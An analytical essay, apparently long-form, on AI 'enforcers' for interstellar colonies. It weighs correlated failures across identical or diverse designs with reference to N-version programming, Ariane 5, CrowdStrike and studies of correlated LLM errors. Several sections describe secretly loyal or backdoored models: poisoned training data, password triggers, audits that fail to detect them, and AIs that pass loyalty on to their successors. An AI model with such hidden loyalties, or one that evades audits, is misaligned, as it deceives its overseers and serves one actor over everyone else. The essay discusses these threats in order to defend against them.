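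Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has argued in essays on liberty beyond the Earth that settlements on airless worlds favor tyranny, because nobody there can leave and live off the land, and whoever controls the oxygen can threaten everyone's life. An enforcer limited to preventing galactic disasters would not act against such a tyrant. Adding even a modest rule protecting property could lead it to defend the tyrant, because rebels who seized the oxygen plant would be stealing it.

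Privacy is easier to protect, at least in theory. Forethought points to "structured transparency", a set of proposals for letting an inspector learn one fact without learning anything else. A sniffer dog is the usual illustration, since it reveals whether a suitcase contains explosives but not what the owner reads. A digital version might work like this:

1. The enforcer and the colonists agree on a program that recognises forbidden experiments, and everyone can read it. (If the program itself would reveal how to do the experiment, only trusted auditors can.)
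2. The program runs inside the laboratory's own computers and sees everything there.
3. It sends out a single answer, "clear" or "inspect".
4. A cryptographic proof shows that the agreed program ran on the laboratory's real, complete data.

Some innocent people would still lose their privacy. Suppose the program checks each of a colony's million laboratories every day and wrongly orders an inspection once in a million checks. The enforcer would then search one innocent laboratory a day. If a real plot occurs once in a thousand years, there would be about 365,000 false alarms for each real one. But each laboratory would be wrongly searched only about once in 2,700 years, which most people would accept. Checking minds for signs of torture would feel very different, even with the same error rate, because the program would have to look at what the minds were experiencing.

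The harder problem is that nobody in the colony can sue, sack or vote out the enforcer, as people usually can with an inspector bound by structured transparency. The limit works only if the enforcer keeps to the single answer, even though it could take the rest of the information. Forethought itself says that people shouldn't trust any present government with this power, because tools for finding terrorists also find dissidents. It expects that builders will eventually be able to make provably secure AI with a precisely specified job, so the colony's protection depends on that proof.

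### Switching the enforcers off

The enforcers could be temporary. Forethought suggests they could switch themselves off once the galaxies have lost contact and a disaster in one can no longer spread to the rest.

Galaxies that are now 10 million light-years apart will lose contact in about 130 billion years, almost ten times the present age of the universe. But the dimmest stars may shine for ten trillion years. If lives were spread evenly over that time, only about 1.3% of them would pass under an enforcer. Forethought thinks the share could be smaller still if civilisation stayed dormant for billions of years first, which might make sense because computers can do more with the same energy in a colder universe.

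The calculation assumes that people survive after the enforcers stop. If one colony could destroy its own galaxy with vacuum decay, a galaxy with billions of unsupervised colonies would probably not last long, just as the whole civilisation wouldn't have without enforcers. Most of the free lives expected under the plan would then never happen. Turning the enforcers off makes sense if the local danger has gone, or if the inhabitants of each galaxy have built something better. It would be safer to let the inhabitants decide, with the enforcers ending unless they vote to renew them.

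An enforcer that simply stopped would also leave the strongest arsenal in the colony to whoever reached it first, so it would have to dismantle its weapons in public, over years, while it was still strong enough to keep order. Its builders would have to design it to do this after 130 billion years of working to stay dominant.

Forethought's support for the plan depends on a strong guarantee that the enforcer would uphold only the narrow code. That guarantee concerns obedience, but a perfectly obedient enforcer could still govern almost everything if the code required it to prevent suffering and defined suffering broadly. The guarantee would also have to cover the code's definitions, which depend on unanswered questions about minds, ownership and tyranny.

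## What if every enforcer has the same flaw?

Exact copying preserves any mistakes the builders made in the first enforcer. A group of seven replicas can outvote two faulty members, but if all seven have had the same fault since they were made, they will agree on the wrong answer, and so will the replicas in every other colony. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes all the supposedly independent copies fail together. A meteor can cause one by destroying every stored copy of a file, and a design flaw can do as much harm while leaving every file intact.

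Such a flaw could arise in several ways:

- The builders make an honest mistake, such as a blind spot in how the enforcer recognises weapons.
- Somebody alters the original before launch, so that every copy secretly serves them.
- The enforcer works as intended until somebody in a colony discovers a trick that defeats it, and the trick works against all the others too.

### One design or ten?

Forethought acknowledges that a bug in identical enforcers would be a disaster, because each one can overpower its colony. It suggests building enforcers with very different designs that uphold the same rules. But it warns that each added design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed, and a single flawed design may let a colony destroy its neighbours.

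Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed design fails in every colony that relies on it. With ten designs spread over different colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%.

Alternatively, each colony could have enforcers of three different designs, deciding by majority vote. Such a group fails only if at least two of the designs are flawed. The chance of that is about 0.03%, the same as for three stored copies of a bit.

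| Arrangement | Chance of losing every colony, if one failed colony destroys the rest | Chance of losing every colony, if damage stays local | Average share of colonies lost, if damage stays local |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each in a tenth of the colonies | 9.6% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 1% |
| Three designs voting in every colony | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

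Spreading ten designs over the colonies doesn't reduce the average loss, even if the damage stays local. But in that case some colonies will almost certainly survive, and they can resettle the others. This helps if the flaw leads to tyranny or torture in some colonies, but if it lets somebody trigger vacuum decay, ten designs are almost ten times as dangerous as one. If a flawed design has a chance *g* of destroying all the other colonies too, the chance of losing everything with ten designs is about 0.1 × *g*. That is less than the 1% risk with a single design only if *g* is below about one in ten.

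Ten separate designs are the best way to make sure that some colonies survive if the damage stays local. Voting is the best arrangement in the other two columns, though each probe would have to carry three different minds. But the 0.03% assumes that the designs' flaws are independent. Suppose instead that part of each design's 1% risk comes from a mistake that all the designs share:

| Part of the risk that all designs share | Three designs voting | Five designs voting |
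|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If a tenth of the risk is shared, three designs are four times as likely to fail as they would be if their failures were independent, and adding two more hardly helps. Researchers have measured how often separately built systems make the same mistakes, first with computer programs and more recently with AI.

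### Twenty-seven programs for one missile

N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in the 1970s, is the same idea on a smaller scale. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the finished programs vote on every output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether these programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

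Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But this happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

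Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

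Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students blamed casual programming. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that nobody had shown that a stricter process would make failures independent. A NASA-led group had since tested 20 programs from four universities, written under a process much closer to the one the critics recommended, and also found that failures were not independent.

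Voting still helped. In the original experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about one in a million. In NASA's version of the experiment, voting cut failures from about 6,000 in a million to 200.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI systems instead of students. They made 69 attempts, one for each combination of 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through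 three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' systems.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting a single program that failed more than 10,000 times, over half of all failures. Voting can't correct a mistake that two members of a group share, and nearly a third of groups still failed on some inputs.

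Ron and colleagues traced a few of the failures to an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification. Enforcers of different designs would have this problem too, because they would all work from a shared code. If its definition of a probe or a weapon is unclear, ten separate teams might misread it in the same way.

### Backups and updates

Engineers used to machines breaking at random can overlook flaws that identical machines share. On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. It had two identical computers for tracking its movements, one in use and one as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the backup shut down first, and the one in use followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer treated the failed unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine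 nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

Both computers ran software from the older Ariane 4. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that couldn't hold large values. The number had stayed small enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The new rocket didn't need the calculation after lift-off, but the engineers kept it because they preferred not to change software that had worked well.

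The Board criticised a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. The designers assumed that an error meant a broken computer, so they made the computer shut down and let its backup take over. This switched off two healthy computers. An enforcer would have the same weakness if each replica shut down whenever it detected an internal error, since one unforeseen measurement could shut down all of them. The Board recommended that such computers keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down. That is harder to recommend for an armed machine, which could do a lot of harm by continuing to act on a mistake.

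A shared flaw can also arrive later, in an update. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine file to its customers' Windows computers, and many of them crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted critical services around the world.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new file made a program look for the 21st item in a list that had only 20. A separate checking program should have caught the mistake, but it was also written for a list of 21, so it approved the file. CrowdStrike's earlier tests hadn't revealed the problem because their setting for the 21st item accepted anything, so the program never had to look for it.

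The faulty file was available for only 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). Linux and Mac computers didn't use it and kept working, so an organisation with a mix of systems lost only some of its machines. Getting 99% of the Windows machines back online took about ten days, even with hundreds of Microsoft engineers helping. If an update crashed an enforcer, the colonists might not want to help it restart.

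### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Nobody writes an AI system's behaviour line by line, so programming experiments are only a rough guide to enforcers. Comparisons of language models from different companies are probably a better guide. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%.

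Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The similarity among accurate models might partly come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models will all give the correct answer and the test will count it as a shared error. But models also learn from much of the same text, which would give them real errors in common.

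Voting among models that share a flaw can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

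Predictions about the future show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the squared error by

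*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*.

For three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2, the error falls by 53%. At a correlation of 0.77, it falls by only 15%, and adding more models could not bring the total reduction above 23%.

Greater variety helps. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by running their answers through a compression program. Two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. On ten unrelated tests, the least similar pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but this excess was 48% smaller than for the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no effect on it. The designers of an enforcer therefore couldn't assume that two systems would make different mistakes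 just because they expressed different opinions.

These models are a poor test of what is possible, because their makers weren't trying to avoid making the same mistakes as their competitors. The builders of enforcers could use separate teams, training data and methods for each design. Voting made the programs in the three experiments between 3 and 30 times more reliable. As a loose guide, the same improvement would cut a 1% chance of a flawed enforcer to between 0.03% and 0.3%. That would be well worth having, but the cut would probably be smaller if the designs shared most of their training data.

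### Who controls the original?

If someone sabotaged the design once, before the first launch, every probe would carry the altered version. Each colony's copy would still match the checksum from Earth, because the builders would have calculated the checksum after the sabotage.

The most likely form of sabotage is a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term for a model that somebody has deliberately made to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a government, a company or a single executive, without telling the people who use or inspect it. The model might act only after receiving a password, or constantly look for chances to help that actor. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* considers how an attacker could create such a model by slipping harmful examples into its training data, and then use it to seize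 power. The attacker might be a foreign government with skilled hackers, an employee, or another AI system with goals of its own.

Researchers have already built simple versions of this kind of flaw. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that Lamerton and Roger trained small models to favour a particular actor under certain conditions. Auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't reliably tell them from normal ones. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what they were looking for. Another team used only 32 poisoned training examples to put a hidden weakness into a safety filter, so an attacker might corrupt the monitor as well as the model.

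In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a widely used model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended, which may well be true, but the case shows how a model could favour one person without any announcement.

The enforcer design would be a more tempting target than any current AI system, because whoever controlled it would control every colony for as long as the enforcers lasted. Suppose 1,000 people could each alter the design alone, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of trying and succeeding. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10%. If every change needs two willing people, the chance falls to about 0.5%, even if every willing pair found each other. This protection would disappear if all the reviewers relied on the same AI system to check the work, because corrupting that system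 would compromise every review at once.

AI systems that help to build other AI systems could also pass on a secret loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research and tamper with the training of their successors to make them loyal too. If the same AI helped to build all three of a colony's enforcer designs, all three might share the same loyalty, and a majority vote among them would not correct for it.

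*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more hopeful, because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. Testers can look for favouritism by giving an enforcer pairs of cases that are identical except for the names. If it holds one family's probe for inspection and releases the other's, something is wrong. This test would probably catch an enforcer that always favours its master, but not one that does so only after receiving a secret password.

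### Letting rivals inspect it

Any single inspector could be the saboteur, so countries that distrust one another could each build the enforcer from the same published data and instructions. If they fix the order of every calculation, they should all get exactly the same file. A country that got a different checksum would know that somebody had interfered with one of the training runs. Comparing checksums wouldn't reveal poisoned examples in the shared data, because every country would train on them.

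The tools need checking too. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. The compiler adds the back door whenever it translates the login program. It also adds the code that does this whenever it translates a new version of the compiler. Even a careful reading of the source code then won't reveal the back door.

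The remedy is a second compiler from an unrelated source. An inspector uses it to translate the suspect compiler's clean source code, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the final program is identical to the suspect compiler, there is no hidden trick, unless both compilers contain it. Having a second, independent design is therefore useful even if the builders launch only one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly recommends that governments buy AI from several companies and get their testing tools from somebody else.

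Anything published for honest inspectors is also available to attackers. Colonists who had the full design could secretly run their own copy of the enforcer and practise against it until they found an attack that worked.

### When somebody finds a weakness

If every enforcer had the same design, rebels in every colony would be trying to defeat the same machine. With 10 billion colonies, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per century of finding an attack, about ten would find one every century. Each could free itself from its own enforcer and also broadcast the method. No warning could overtake that broadcast, just as none could overtake a forged amendment.

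The enforcers might receive the attack method at the same moment as the rebels, and could repair themselves before anyone had time to use it. This is plausible for a software bug, which an AI system might fix in hours. It's less plausible if the attack exploits how the enforcer thinks, because the repair would have to change that thinking, and the enforcer's copies would no longer match the master from Earth.

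Builders could also vary the details of each enforcer without changing its design. Most modern operating systems place programs at random locations in a computer's memory, so an attack that relies on a particular location usually fails on the next machine. Each colony's enforcer could choose its own random arrangement on arrival. This would make some attacks much harder to repeat, but it wouldn't help against an argument that persuades every copy of the same mind.

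With ten enforcer designs, a broadcast exploit would work in only about a tenth of the colonies. But rebels everywhere would look for the weakest of the ten, and their own colony might use it.

### Proofs

A mathematical proof can rule out some mistakes in every copy at once. Engineers could prove, for example, that a program will never look for the 21st item in a list of 20. Mathematicians and engineers have gone much further with seL4, a small operating-system core, by proving that its code does what its specification requires.

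A proof that the software was correct might not have saved Ariane 5. To show that the conversion was safe, the engineers would have had to assume a limit on the rocket's horizontal speed. The companies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the computers' specification. If the engineers had taken that limit from Ariane 4's flight path, they could have completed the proof and still lost the rocket.

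Nobody knows how to state "recognises every dangerous weapon" precisely enough to prove that an enforcer does it. Proofs about narrow parts of the system are more promising. Builders might prove that the launch lock opens only if the probe carries a copy with the right checksum, or that the weapons fire only after five of seven replicas sign the order. Those limits would hold even if the AI giving the orders was flawed, provided that the hardware worked and nobody had fooled the sensors.

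An enforcer could also use different voting rules for different actions. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway control system that ran two separately written programs and switched the signals to red whenever they disagreed. A colony with three enforcer designs could let any one of them stop a probe from launching, but require all three to agree before using weapons. If each design had an independent 1% chance of missing a certain danger, the chance that all three missed it would be one in a million. False alarms would be more common, because if each design also had an independent 1% chance of stopping a safe probe, the chance that at least one did so would be about 3%. Colonists could tolerate some delays, but a group racing its neighbours to the next star might not.

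### Trials before launch and after it

Realistic tests would catch many shared mistakes. The Ariane Board found that a simulated Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault, but nobody had run one on the real computers. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to start running such tests.

However, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets the very low failure rates required for life-critical use. They also argue that experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently at those rates. If two independent designs each fail once in a million trials, they will fail together once in a trillion, which is too rare for engineers to confirm by testing.

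The solar system would be a good place for long trials, because messages take hours at most and people could still switch off a faulty enforcer. Suppose 1,000 space habitats each ran one for a century without a failure. Engineers could then be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 3 in 100,000 per year. At that rate, an enforcer would still fail about 30 times in a million years. Habitats near Earth would also differ from a colony that has used all the power of its star, just as Ariane 4 differed from Ariane 5.

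The next precaution is to send enforcers out in stages. Since 2024 CrowdStrike has sent new files to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. This would almost certainly have kept the faulty file from spreading widely, because the file crashed computers within minutes. An enforcer's flaws might take much longer to appear. If a flaw appears on average once per century in every 100 colonies, 100 early colonies would have a 95% chance of revealing it within 300 years. People would have to delay the rest of the settlement for those 300 years, plus the time the news took to get back.

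A staged release is useful only if civilization can survive the first failure. It would work well for flaws that let a colony leave without an enforcer or mistreat its people, but not for one that let somebody trigger vacuum decay. The first colonies would therefore have to avoid the most dangerous physics experiments until the trial ended, and the enforcers being tested would have to uphold that ban.
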